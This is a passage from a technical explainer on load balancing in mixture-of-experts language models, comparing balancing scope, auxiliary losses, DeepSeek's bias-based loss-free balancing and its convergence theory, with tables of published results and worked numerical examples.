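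Perplexity fell by 1.4% to 3.0%. Accuracy generally improved too, but the results were noisier. In the longer run of the smallest model, for instance, counting over 128 sequences gave 28.8% on GSM8K and counting over 512 gave 25.4%, although perplexity was slightly better with 512.

In the runs on 400 billion tokens, the widest direct count covered 512 of the 1,024 sequences in a batch. Covering the other half would probably have added little. The smallest model's perplexity fell from 7.383 with 2 sequences to 7.198 with 512, but most of this gain came before 128. Adding the buffer to a count over 128 sequences gave 7.199, almost the same perplexity as counting over 512. At narrow scope, the researchers also tried using six experts per token instead of four, which raised the computation in selected experts by half but helped less than widening the scope from 2 to 8 sequences.

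Widening the scope and lowering the loss weight both make the balancing loss more lenient, but widening the scope improved perplexity more. At narrow scope, cutting the weight from 0.008 to 0.004 improved perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and a further cut to 0.001 gave 8.159. The wider scope reached 8.038 with the weight still at 0.008.

Nearly all of the gain from the global loss came from the variety of the tokens, rather than from the more accurate load estimates that counting more tokens might give. Qiu and colleagues tested this by pooling the selections from all devices and computing the loads from a random sample of tokens as large as one micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041 with this sample, compared with 8.038 for the global loss and 8.167 for the usual one. In the longer run, where the micro-batch held two sequences, the values in the same order were 7.214, 7.198 and 7.383.

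Four sequences of 4,096 tokens, with each token routed to four of 64 experts, produce about 65,000 assignments, or around 1,000 per expert. If the tokens were a random sample, chance would typically change an expert's count by about 3%, but drawing them from a single domain can distort the loads much more.

The scope mattered at every stage of training. When the researchers widened it from 2 to 512 sequences after a tenth of the training steps, the final perplexity was 7.283, which was only about half the improvement from using the wide scope from the start. Widening it halfway through gave 7.322. Routers apparently settle many of their choices early, as other studies have reported. Starting with the wide scope and narrowing it halfway through gave 7.373, almost as bad as using the narrow scope throughout.

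### Experts for domains

Balancing over a wider scope also changed which tokens each expert received. Qiu and colleagues measured how often the routers selected each expert on held-out text from several domains. With narrow scope, the routers selected all experts almost equally often for English literature. They selected a few experts somewhat more often for code and mathematics, but no expert's frequency exceeded 0.15. With wide scope, many experts exceeded 0.2 in mathematics. Chinese law, Chinese literature and other Chinese text shared many of their most frequently selected experts, but few of these were among the most frequent for code.

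Routing also became more decisive. The selected experts' scores had a higher total in every layer, especially in domains that relied on a few frequently used experts. These measurements cover how tokens were assigned to experts, not whether the experts performed different functions, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine specialization more rigorously.

Falke and colleagues, at Amazon, measured this kind of specialization more directly. They built a training mix from equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, and trained small models with 32 experts, four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own. For each expert, they calculated the share of its tokens that came from its most common language. They averaged this share over the experts and called the result routing purity. They left out tokens such as digits and punctuation,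 which appear in every language. In the example with four domains, purity would be 0.25 if the load were balanced within each sequence, and 1 if each domain had two experts of its own.

They compared purity with expert utilization, which is the sum over experts of the smaller of $f_i$ and $1/N$. For four experts, loads of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give a utilization of $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8$, and even loads would give 1. With a scope of one sequence, weakening the balancing loss raised purity and lowered utilization in a nearly linear tradeoff. As the scope grew towards the full batch of 64 sequences, models could have both high purity and high utilization, and these models also had lower validation loss.

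The data set favors this result because its domains are equal in size, so balance and specialization do not conflict once the scope is wide enough. A wider scope would not remove the conflict described in the previous section, where the types of token make up unequal shares of the whole training data. However, the pattern also appeared when the researchers used seven languages or 40 experts, so that the number of languages no longer matched the number of experts.

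They then trained a model with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of ordinary training data, counting load over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Validation loss fell each time the number of sequences increased. Utilization was about 0.96 in all three runs, so more even use of the experts cannot explain the gain. The improvement was largest on specialized text such as scientific papers and mathematics. This suggests that domain experts contributed, although purity is not defined for data without clear domains.

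### Scope compared with the choice of method

Bias balancing, which the next section describes, adjusts a number for each expert according to its load, so the load must again be counted over some scope. Qiu and colleagues tested it in their smallest model. Counting over 4 sequences gave a perplexity of 8.521, and counting over 512 gave 8.080. The scope affected perplexity even more with bias balancing than with the balancing loss. At the wide scope, the balancing loss gave a perplexity only 0.042 lower than bias balancing. This difference may have another cause, since the runs with bias balancing used sigmoid scores and the others used a softmax.

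DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-V3, made a similar comparison. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives validation losses for models that balanced load within each sequence or over the whole batch:

| Model size | Balancing loss per sequence | Balancing loss per batch | Bias balancing per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.258 | 2.253 | 2.253 |
| 3 billion | 2.085 | 2.080 | 2.080 |

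At both sizes, widening the scope lowered the loss by 0.005. Switching from a balancing loss to bias balancing at the same scope left the loss unchanged to three decimal places, so the gain in these tests came from the wider scope.

The gain is small. Validation loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a 0.005 drop in loss lowers perplexity by about 0.5%, well below the 1.4% to 3.0% that Qiu and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and data, and perhaps balancing losses of different strength, any of which could explain the gap.

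The DeepSeek result also affects how to interpret the 0.06 drop in perplexity that Wang, Gao and colleagues reported for bias balancing at one billion parameters. In DeepSeek's model of the same size, moving from sequence to batch scope lowered perplexity from about 9.56 to 9.52. Qiu and colleagues point out that the original paper did not stress which tokens the loads covered. If its comparison also used a loss computed over fewer tokens than the bias, the difference in scope could account for most of the 0.06 drop.

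DeepSeek's evidence on specialization has the same problem. The report plots expert loads for two models with 16 billion parameters on three domains of the Pile, a public collection of text. The model with bias balancing has more uneven loads within each domain, which indicates stronger assignment specialization. DeepSeek balanced one model with an auxiliary loss and the other with a bias over the whole batch. It attributes the result to the difference in scope, but the method differs too, so the comparison cannot show which of them produced the pattern. A third model with an auxiliary loss over the whole batch would have separated their effects.

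In small experiments, Falke and colleagues also tested two methods that assign tokens to experts by solving an allocation problem over a group of tokens. Across 98 configurations, the choice of method mattered much less than the scope, and all four methods worked well when the scope was large. However, they tested bias balancing only over the global batch, so their results do not show how it behaves at narrow scope.

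### Uneven load in small batches and in use

Balancing over a large batch allows imbalance in any small part of it, which can slow training. In the example with four domains, suppose each of the eight experts has its own device. If the system processes the code sequence alone, two devices handle 400 tokens each while the other six wait. This step takes four times as long as it would with an even split, which would give every device 100 tokens. If the system processes all four sequences at once, every device handles 400 tokens and none waits.

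DeepSeek relies on this averaging. It spreads both the experts and the data over many devices, so each expert receives tokens from a large and varied group at every step. Alongside the bias, it also uses a very weak balancing loss within each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance.

Qiu and colleagues measured how much wide-scope balancing slowed the training of their 43-billion-parameter model. A training step took 1.55 seconds with narrow scope and 1.64 seconds, or 5.8% longer, with wide scope. Communication between devices accounted for about one percentage point of the increase, and most of the rest came from uneven load within small groups. When they added a second balancing loss over each micro-batch, with 1% of the weight of the global loss, the step time fell to 1.59 seconds, 2.6% above the narrow-scope time, and perplexity rose slightly from 5.779 to 5.795. Their claim of less than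 3% extra time therefore applies to the two losses combined, not to the global loss alone.

A strict capacity limit can make the drawbacks of balancing over a wide scope much worse, because a domain that relies on a few experts soon exceeds their capacity and the excess tokens are skipped. Falke and colleagues found that the harm from skipped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization. Their best models used a wide scope when there was no limit, but under a strict limit, strong balancing within small groups gave the lowest validation loss because no other setting kept enough tokens within capacity.

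Imbalance can also appear after training, because users may send a different mix of text from the one the router learned to balance. If most requests to the example model concern programming, experts 1 and 2 receive most of the work. A model that had learned to balance every sequence would spread the same requests over all eight experts. DeepSeek handles such shifts by running extra copies of experts when it serves the model.

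*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* shows a related effect during training. Halfway through each run, the researchers abruptly switched the data to GitHub code. A variant of bias balancing, which had balanced the earlier data most closely, became unbalanced after the switch because its biases fitted the old mix. The imbalance soon faded as the biases adjusted. In a deployed model the biases normally stay fixed, so the imbalance would last as long as the change in requests.

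### Models that use global scope

Several recent models count load over the global batch. According to Li, Qwen3-235B-A22B sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, has no shared expert (one that processes every token), and relies on balance over the global batch to let commonly used abilities form among the ordinary experts. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) also lists Qwen3 as a model with a global balancing loss, and names DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL as examples of bias balancing. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) explicitly follows Qiu and colleagues and averages the loads across all parallel groups.

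Some designs nearly require balancing over a wide scope. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained a model in which all tokens of a document must choose from a limited pool of experts. For each document, the router averages its scores over all tokens and keeps the experts with the highest averages. Balancing within a micro-batch made training unstable because it pushed each document's tokens towards many experts while the pool restricted them to a few. Balancing over the global batch removed most of this conflict, since different documents could use different pools.

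The EMO experiment also suggests that balancing over a wide scope may not be enough to make experts specialize in domains. The researchers compared EMO with a standard model that had the same architecture and, apparently, the same global balancing. When they grouped tokens by routing scores, the standard model's groups mostly matched word classes such as prepositions and proper names, while EMO's matched subjects such as health or politics. They then kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each subject. The standard model lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, while EMO lost about 1.

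The domain frequencies that Qiu and colleagues measured are compatible with a router that bases most of its choices on the kind of word, since such a router can still select an expert more often in mathematics than elsewhere. Global balancing removes the pressure to spread each domain over all the experts, but it does not push the router to send a domain's tokens to the same experts.

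## Bias balancing without an auxiliary loss

A balancing loss evens out the load by changing the router's scores, and its gradient also reaches every earlier layer. In 2024 Wang and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, proposed Loss-Free Balancing, which corrects the selection of experts and leaves the scores alone. It gives each expert a bias, a number that the layer adds to the expert's routing score when it selects experts. The training system adjusts the bias after every step according to the expert's load.

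### The algorithm

All biases $b_i$ start at zero. For each token, the layer selects the $k$ experts with the highest sums $s_i + b_i$. The gate value of a selected expert is still its plain score:

$$g_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i + b_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest sums} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After each batch, the system counts the tokens $c_i$ that each expert received and compares them with the mean count $\bar c$. It then moves every bias by a fixed step $u$, usually 0.001:

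$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

The sign is 1 for an expert with fewer tokens than the mean, −1 for one with more, and 0 for one exactly at the mean.

Suppose a layer has three experts and selects one per token. A token has scores of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.30, and the biases are −0.05, 0.02 and 0.03. The sums are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so expert 2 processes the token although expert 1 has the higher score. The gate value is still expert 2's original score, 0.58, so the bias affects whether expert 2 contributes but not how much.

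In the earlier example, four experts receive 400, 250, 200 and 150 of 1,000 tokens, so the mean is 250. The update lowers expert 1's bias by 0.001, leaves expert 2's unchanged, and raises the other two by 0.001. Expert 4's bias rises by the same amount as expert 3's, even though expert 4 is twice as far below the mean. Adding the same number to every bias would leave every ranking unchanged, so only the differences between biases matter.

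### Why nearly tied tokens move first

A token moves from expert 1 to expert 2 once $b_2 - b_1$ exceeds $s_1 - s_2$. If expert 1 is overloaded and expert 2 underloaded, $b_2 - b_1$ grows by 0.002 per step. Starting from zero, a token with scores of 0.62 and 0.58 would move after just over 20 steps, but one with scores of 0.90 and 0.30 would take just over 300. If moving the nearly tied tokens is enough to even out the load, the bias difference stops growing and the second token stays with expert 1.

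Bias balancing therefore moves the tokens that lose the least routing score by switching experts. This holds for any set of biases because the layer selects the assignment with the highest total of $s_i + b_i$. Any other assignment with the same loads has the same total bias, so its total routing score cannot be higher. But the scores are only the router's estimate of how well an expert suits a token, and that estimate may be poor early in training.

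A balancing loss, by contrast, also changes the scores of tokens that are far from switching experts. In the earlier table of gradients, it lowered a token's score for a busy expert from 0.7 even though the next-best score was 0.1. A bias would not change that token's scores, and it would change the token's selection only if the next-best expert's bias exceeded the busy expert's by more than 0.6.

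### What "no interference gradient" covers

Wang and colleagues call the gradient of a balancing loss an interference gradient and state that their method produces none. This is correct in a narrow sense, because the model trains only on the task loss. The biases enter only the selection step, which passes no gradient, and the rule that updates them is not a gradient step. Training therefore does not push the router's vectors, or the layers below, to even out the load.

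However, the biases decide which experts process a token and therefore receive a gradient from the task loss. In the example with three experts, the token trains expert 2 instead of expert 1, although the router gave expert 1 the highest score. With sigmoid scores and one selected expert, the token's gradient also changes the router's score only for expert 2. If expert 2 learns to handle such tokens well, that score can rise above expert 1's, and the token would then go to expert 2 even without the bias.

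Bias balancing therefore still sends some tokens to unsuitable experts, which is the first step in the feedback loop that Guo and colleagues proposed. In the earlier example with four token types of unequal frequency, equal loads force some mixing under any method. Bias balancing does remove the auxiliary loss's direct pressure on the scores and its extra gradients in other layers. How much of the damage these caused is an empirical question.

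### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues first compared bias balancing with a balancing loss, weighted at 0.001, on a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and a three-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion. Each expert layer had two shared experts and 64 ordinary, or routed, experts, and each token used six of the routed ones. The router computed its scores with a sigmoid. They tuned the step $u$ only on the smaller model and reused it for the larger one.

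Perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger, about 0.6% in each case. The load also became far more even, with MaxVio falling from 0.72 to 0.04 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the larger.

These values cover a validation set of about 70 million tokens. The researchers also computed MaxVio over smaller groups of tokens. As the groups grew, MaxVio kept falling with bias balancing but leveled off with the balancing loss. This makes sense if most of the imbalance under bias balancing is local and averages out, while the balancing loss trades off against the task loss and leaves some experts with persistently higher loads.

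Perplexity was best at $u = 0.001$. With $u = 0.0001$, a bias needs 2,000 steps, or 5% of the smaller model's training, to reach 0.2, and the load was poorly balanced early on. With $u = 0.01$, a bias needs only 20 steps to reach 0.2, but the biases kept fluctuating and balance became worse later in training.

The researchers also tried a step proportional to the error $\bar c - c_i$, and a bias that multiplies the score instead of adding to it. The results for the smaller model were:

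| Variant | $u$ | Perplexity | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added bias, fixed step | 0.001 | 9.50 | 0.044 |
| Added bias, proportional step | 0.01 | 9.53 | 0.028 |
| Added bias, proportional step | 0.001 | 9.51 | 0.036 |
| Added bias, proportional step | 0.0001 | 9.51 | 0.040 |
| Multiplied bias | 0.01 | 9.52 | 0.041 |
| Multiplied bias | 0.001 | 9.52 | 0.036 |
| Multiplied bias | 0.0001 | 9.54 | 0.048 |

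Every variant had a lower perplexity than the model trained with the balancing loss, so the gain did not depend on the exact rule. Closer balance did not bring better predictions, as the variant with the lowest MaxVio had the second-worst perplexity in the table.

The proportional step must use a rescaled error, although the published algorithm defines the error as a number of tokens. A batch gave each expert about 221,000 assignments on average. An expert 1% off the mean would have an error of about 2,200 tokens, and even with $u = 0.001$ its bias would change by 2.2, more than the range of a sigmoid. Anyone reusing these values of $u$ would need to know the scale, though it matters less for the fixed step, which ignores the size of the error.

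### How much of the gain came from the bias

The comparison changed the scope of balancing as well as the method. Wang and colleagues define the baseline's loss over a single sequence but count loads for the bias over a batch. As the previous section showed, widening the scope alone lowers perplexity.

The baseline's loss may also have been unusually harmful because, with raw sigmoid scores, it lowers the score of every expert that has any load. Softmax scores cannot all fall together because they sum to one. These models used the raw sigmoid scores as gate values, so lower scores would have shrunk the routed experts' contributions. The experts could compensate by producing larger outputs, but training would have to work against the loss.

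With a softmax, bias balancing's advantage in perplexity almost disappeared (9.599, against 9.604 with the balancing loss), although MaxVio fell from 0.937 to 0.027. Unlike in the sigmoid runs, the researchers had tuned the balancing loss here purely for perplexity. They also switched to the proportional step, because with a softmax the gap between two experts' scores depends on the scores of all the others.

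The softmax result does not show which of these differences removed the gain. The score function affected perplexity more than the balancing method did. When both models used bias balancing, the sigmoid model's perplexity was about 0.10 lower than the softmax model's.

### DeepSeek-V3's larger comparison

DeepSeek repeated the comparison at a much larger scale before using the method in DeepSeek-V3. It trained a model with 15.7 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 228.7 billion on 578 billion tokens, each once with balancing losses only and once with bias balancing only. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the following results, in which the first row measures prediction error in bits per byte of text and the others are percentage scores:

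| Test | 15.7 billion: losses → bias | 228.7 billion: losses → bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pile (lower is better) | 0.727 → 0.724 | 0.656 → 0.652 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 37.3 → 39.3 | 66.7 → 67.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.0 → 51.8 | 68.3 → 67.2 |
| DROP (reading) | 38.1 → 39.0 | 67.1 → 67.1 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 58.3 → 58.5 | 66.7 → 67.7 |
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 23.2 → 23.4 | 27.1 → 28.1 |
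| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 → 22.6 | 40.2 → 46.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 36.6 → 35.8 | 59.2 → 61.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 27.1 → 29.6 | 70.7 → 74.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 10.9 → 11.1 | 37.2 → 39.6 |

Bias balancing did better on most tests at both sizes. MBPP fell by 0.8 points in the smaller model and MMLU by 1.1 points in the larger one, while the larger model's DROP score did not change. Bits per byte improved by 0.4% and 0.6%, in line with the modest perplexity gains in the 2024 experiments.

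The largest gain, from 40.2 to 46.3 on HumanEval, is only ten more solved problems out of 164, and the smaller model's gain is one problem. The fall on MMLU is harder to attribute to a small test, since MMLU has about 14,000 questions, though two training runs can differ by chance. GSM8K scores are also unstable. Two otherwise similar runs by Qiu and colleagues differed by 3.4 points, which is close to the 3.8-point gain here.

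The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the bias. The larger baseline took the strengths of its balancing losses from DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model that, according to Li, balanced experts, devices and communication separately. Replacing those losses with a bias therefore removed several balancing terms at once and also widened the scope of balancing. The results are good evidence that DeepSeek improved on its previous method, but weaker evidence that a bias works better than a well-chosen balancing loss.

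### The balancing loss that DeepSeek-V3 keeps

DeepSeek-V3 used both a bias and a balancing loss that guards against extreme imbalance within a sequence. The loss has a weight of 0.0001, a tenth of the weight in the 2024 baseline. As Li points out, it is therefore inaccurate to say that DeepSeek-V3 has no balancing loss.

This loss has the usual form $N \sum f_i P_i$, with loads and mean scores taken over one sequence. Unlike the 2024 baseline, it first divides each sigmoid score by the sum of the token's scores for all experts, giving normalized scores $p_i$ that add up to 1. The gradient on expert $j$'s logit then becomes

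$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial z_j} = \frac{N}{T}\, p_j (1 - s_j)\Big(f_j - \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i p_i\Big)$$

This is the softmax gradient from the second section with an extra factor of $1 - s_j$. It raises the scores of underused experts and lowers those of busy ones, so the loss no longer pushes all scores down.

The printed formula counts each token for the experts with the highest plain scores, without the biases. In the earlier example, it would count the token for expert 1 even though expert 2 processes it. If implemented as printed, the loss acts on the imbalance the router would produce without the biases, so it can keep changing the scores after the biases have evened out the actual load.

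The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* does not measure the effect of this loss separately. In the large comparison, the models with a bias had no balancing loss, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used both a bias and this loss. For the final model, DeepSeek set the step $u$ to 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and to zero for the last 500 billion, which kept the biases fixed from then on. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four groups of processors to reduce communication. No tokens skipped their experts for lack of capacity.

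### Expert choice and future tokens

Expert-choice routing, which Zhou and others proposed in 2022, also balances the load without an auxiliary loss, by letting each expert choose its tokens. Every expert takes the same number of tokens from a group, picking those with the highest scores for it. The load is then exactly even, although some tokens may get more experts than others and some may get none.

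A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, but when an expert chooses its tokens, the choice can depend on later ones. Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring of four tokens. If the scores are 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, it takes the first two. If the third token were a different word with a score of 0.65, the expert would take the first and third instead. Whether the expert processes the second token therefore depends on the third, which the model is supposed to predict from the first two. When the model generates text, it has to process the second token before the third exists.

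Wang and colleagues calculated how much information such choices could carry. If $R = k/N$ is the fraction of experts that process an average token, one layer can pass on more than

$$k \log_2 \frac{1 - R}{R}$$

bits per token. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, $R$ is 1/8 and the formula gives $2 \log_2 7 \approx 5.6$ bits. Nine such layers can carry about 50 bits, while 15 are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000. This is a capacity, though, and a model would still have to learn to use it.

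To test whether models do so, the researchers trained a two-billion-parameter model with expert choice and varied the size of the group from which experts chose tokens. Groups of 8,192 tokens covered four sequences, groups of 2,048 covered one, and groups of 512 covered a quarter of one. With groups of 512, the training loss was abnormally low, by about 10%. This drop disappeared when they shuffled the batch's tokens before forming groups, so that a token's successor was usually in another group.

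This is strong evidence that the model used future tokens in small groups. Larger groups did not show the same drop, so the experiment does not establish how serious the leak is at those sizes. Even a smaller leak would make the measured loss unreliable, which is why Wang and colleagues left expert choice out of their main comparison.

Bias balancing prevents later tokens from influencing the expert selection of earlier ones, because the biases are fixed before the batch arrives. Each token's selection depends only on its own scores and on loads from earlier batches. If the system computed the biases from the sequence it was processing, later tokens could again influence earlier ones. A balancing loss can safely use the current loads, because it affects only the parameter update that follows.

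If an expert accepts every token whose score $s_i$ exceeds a fixed threshold $t_i$, it accepts a token when $s_i - t_i$ is positive, so $-t_i$ acts as a bias. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) notes this similarity to the bias in Loss-Free Balancing. The main remaining difference is that a threshold lets the number of experts per token vary, whereas top-k selection keeps it constant.

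### Bias balancing in models from 2026

DeepSeek still uses this method in the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. As in DeepSeek-V3, the bias update step is 0.001 and the sequence-level balancing loss has a weight of 0.0001. The first three expert layers don't need a bias because a fixed function of the token's identity picks their experts.

DeepSeek-V4 also replaces the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus, $\sqrt{\ln(1 + e^z)}$, where $z$ is the logit. If a token's logits for two experts are 4 and 2, the sigmoid scores are 0.98 and 0.88, a gap of 0.10. The new scores are 2.00 and 1.46, a gap of 0.55. At the same step size $u$, moving the token to the second expert therefore takes more than five times as many bias updates.

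A later model that takes both images and text has two biases per expert, one for each kind of token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that the combined load can hide imbalance within each kind. Suppose expert A receives 400 text tokens and expert B receives 300 text tokens and 100 image tokens. Both receive 400 tokens in total, so a single set of biases would not change. Separate biases would move text towards B and images towards A. Both sets are again updated in steps of 0.001, and the model keeps the small sequence-level loss.

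DeepSeek says the separate biases helped make training stable and efficient, but they also narrow the balancing scope. If images and text must each be spread evenly over all experts, no expert can specialize in images, although experts can still specialize in certain kinds of image or text.

Other developers combine a bias with a sequence-level loss too, often a stronger one:

- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a weight of 0.0005, five times DeepSeek's, chosen to keep the load balanced on data unlike the pretraining mix. The step stays at 0.001 during an initial warm-up and then declines to zero along a cosine curve, because the developers suspected that constant adjustments do harm once routing has settled.
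- *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of how such models scale, uses a weight of 0.001 and no loss over the batch.
- The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a fixed step for the two smaller Trinity models, with an adjustment that re-centers the biases. The largest model uses a smooth step that depends on the size of the error. It also has a sequence-level loss.

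These examples do not show that bias balancing has become the general standard. Qwen3, for instance, uses a balancing loss over the global batch.

Some of the newest designs keep the bias but replace the fixed step used to update it. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, according to its developer's announcement (Kimi, 2026). A secondary source, Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, explains that the fixed step no longer works well with so many experts. Another, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, describes the replacement, quantile balancing, which calculates each expert's bias directly from the distribution of scores.

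A quantile, such as the median, is the value below which a given share of a set of numbers falls. Quantile balancing needs no step size, but *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that it makes the exchange between devices harder. If one device has scores of 1, 2 and 9 and another has 3, 4 and 5, their medians are 2 and 4, which average to 3, but the median of all six scores is 3.5. Averaging the devices' quantiles therefore generally gives the wrong bias. The fixed-step rule avoids this problem because it needs only token counts, which can be summed exactly across devices.

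## When the bias update converges and when it fails

Counting tokens and adjusting biases closely resembles a standard method for dividing a scarce resource. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing*, use this resemblance to prove that the biases even out the load under certain conditions, several of which real training violates. In experiments from 2026, the biases adjusted too slowly in one setting and probably too coarsely in another.

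### Biases as prices

The best balanced assignment for a batch gives each token $k$ experts and each expert exactly $L = kT/N$ tokens, while making the total routing score as high as possible. Finding it exactly in every layer at every step would take too long. A faster approach gives each expert a penalty that rises when the expert receives too many tokens. Each token then picks the $k$ experts with the highest score minus penalty. The bias is the negative of this penalty.

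Take four tokens and two experts, with one expert per token:

| Token | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Without biases, expert 1 gets tokens A, B and C. Once expert 2's bias rises above 0.04, token C switches to expert 2 and each expert has two tokens. The total score is then $0.90 + 0.70 + 0.58 + 0.60 = 2.78$, the highest of any even split.

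The right biases minimize the function

$$D(b) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\text{sum of the } k \text{ highest values of } s_{t,i} + b_i\big] - L\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is token $t$'s score for expert $i$. A small rise in $b_i$ enters the first part once for each of the $c_i$ tokens that use expert $i$, and the second part subtracts it $L$ times. The slope of $D$ is therefore $c_i - L$, the gap between the expert's actual and target load. In the example, with $b_1 = 0$, $D$ falls from 2.82 at $b_2 = 0$ to 2.78 at $b_2 = 0.04$. It stays there until 0.20 and then rises. Its lowest value equals the total score of the best even split.

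$D$ is convex, so all its local minima are global, and moving each bias against the slope of $D$ leads towards them. The token counts give this slope without extra computation. The fixed-step rule uses only the sign of the slope, so it is equivalent to gradient descent with a step size of $u/|c_i - L|$, which differs between experts.

### What the theory guarantees

Han and Zhong prove that if the scores never change and $u$ is small enough, every expert's load comes within $N - 1$ tokens of $L$ after a finite number of updates and stays there. A token switches only to an expert in a less loaded category, for example from overloaded to underloaded. Two tokens can make the same switch in the same update only if their score gaps between the two experts differ by less than $2u$. If $u$ is small enough, at most one token makes each switch, so an expert gains or loses at most $N - 1$ tokens per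 update. An overloaded expert cannot gain tokens, and it cannot stay overloaded forever, because its bias would eventually fall so far that no token would be routed to it.

In the paper's setup, with 64 experts, 6 experts per token and about 262,000 tokens per batch, the target is 24,576 tokens per expert, so a deviation of 63 is only 0.3%. However, the condition on $u$ is very restrictive. All score gaps lie between −1 and 1, so among 262,000 of them some pair must differ by less than 0.000008. The step $u$ must therefore be below 0.000004, and a bias would need about 50,000 updates of that size to reach 0.2. Developers usually set $u$ to 0.001, which is at least 250 times larger, so the guarantee does not cover the rule as they use it.

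Han and Zhong also analyze scores that vary at random. At every step, each expert's scores come from a fixed distribution of its own, independently for each token. The token counts are then noisy, but on average they still give the correct slope, so the load gap is an unbiased stochastic gradient of the expected value of $D$. That expected value also curves upward at some minimum rate $\mu$, provided that the biases stay less than 1 apart. For this case, they replace the sign rule with a step proportional to the load gap, which shrinks with the number of updates $n$:

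$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \frac{1}{\mu n}(L - c_i)$$

They compare $D$ at each step with its value under the best fixed biases and add up the differences, a total known as regret. After $n$ updates, the expected regret is at most

$$\frac{T^2(k - k^2/N)}{2\mu}(1 + \ln n)$$

The logarithm grows so slowly that the average excess per step approaches zero. This result concerns $D$, not MaxVio or the model's predictions, and does not apply to the sign rule.

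Hernanz (2026) points out in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* that both results assume the scores do not respond to the biases. In real training the scores do respond, because each bias affects which tokens an expert learns from. Training the router also changes the scores. A shrinking step is poorly suited to such changes. The values of $1/n$ from step 10,001 to step 20,000 add up to only 0.69, so a constant load gap over those steps would move a bias less than the same gap did in the first step alone.

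The independence assumption is also unrealistic. Tokens from the same document tend to have related scores, and softmax scores for different experts must sum to 1, so they cannot be independent. Han and Zhong plot scores from training runs to show that the score distribution stays fairly stable. This supports the assumption of fixed distributions, but not of independence between tokens or experts.

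They also trained 216 one-billion-parameter models with different balancing rules, learning rates and other settings. The table shows the model with the lowest validation loss for each rule. Imbalance is the average deviation from the target load.

| Rule | Validation loss | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 3.690 | 0.074 |
| Bias, fixed step | 3.654 | 0.089 |
| Bias, proportional step shrinking as $1/n$ | 3.682 | 0.089 |
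| Bias, proportional step shrinking as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 3.646 | 0.090 |

The rule with the regret bound had the highest loss of the three bias rules. Each row comes from a single selected run, and the training text, WikiText-103, is so small that training made more than 200 passes over it. Han and Zhong measured only loss and load, so the experiment doesn't show how the rules affect specialization.

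### A step that is too small or too large

A small simulation shows how the fixed-step rule can go wrong. A layer has two experts and 1,000 tokens per batch, each of which goes to one expert. The tokens' scores for expert 1 minus their scores for expert 2 are spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.3, so expert 1 starts with 750 tokens. The load becomes even when $b_2 - b_1$ reaches 0.1. Each update changes this difference by $2u$, and every change of 0.01 moves 25 tokens. Expert 1 receives these numbers of tokens:

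| Batch | $u = 0.001$ | $u = 0.01$ | $u = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| 2 | 745 | 700 | 250 |
| 3 | 740 | 650 | 750 |
| 4 | 735 | 600 | 250 |
| 5 | 730 | 550 | 750 |
| 6 | 725 | 500 | 250 |

With the middle step, the load is even after five updates. With the largest step, the load switches between 750 and 250 forever because every update overshoots. With the smallest step, the load takes 50 updates to even out, which does little harm if the scores stay fixed.

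Now suppose training also raises every token's score for expert 1 by 0.003 at each step. With $u = 0.001$, the bias difference grows by only 0.002 per step, so the biases fall further behind and expert 1 has all 1,000 tokens after 100 steps. With $u = 0.01$, the biases catch up and then keep the load within about 60 tokens of 500. A suitable $u$ therefore depends on how quickly the router's scores change, but the theory assumes the scores are fixed.

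### The first expert layer under Muon

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, can make the biases fall behind in this way. AdamW, a common optimizer, scales each parameter's update based on the recent size of its gradients. Muon updates each weight matrix as a unit, with about equal strength in every direction. Hernanz, who compared the two optimizers in models with bias balancing, reports that most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use Muon.

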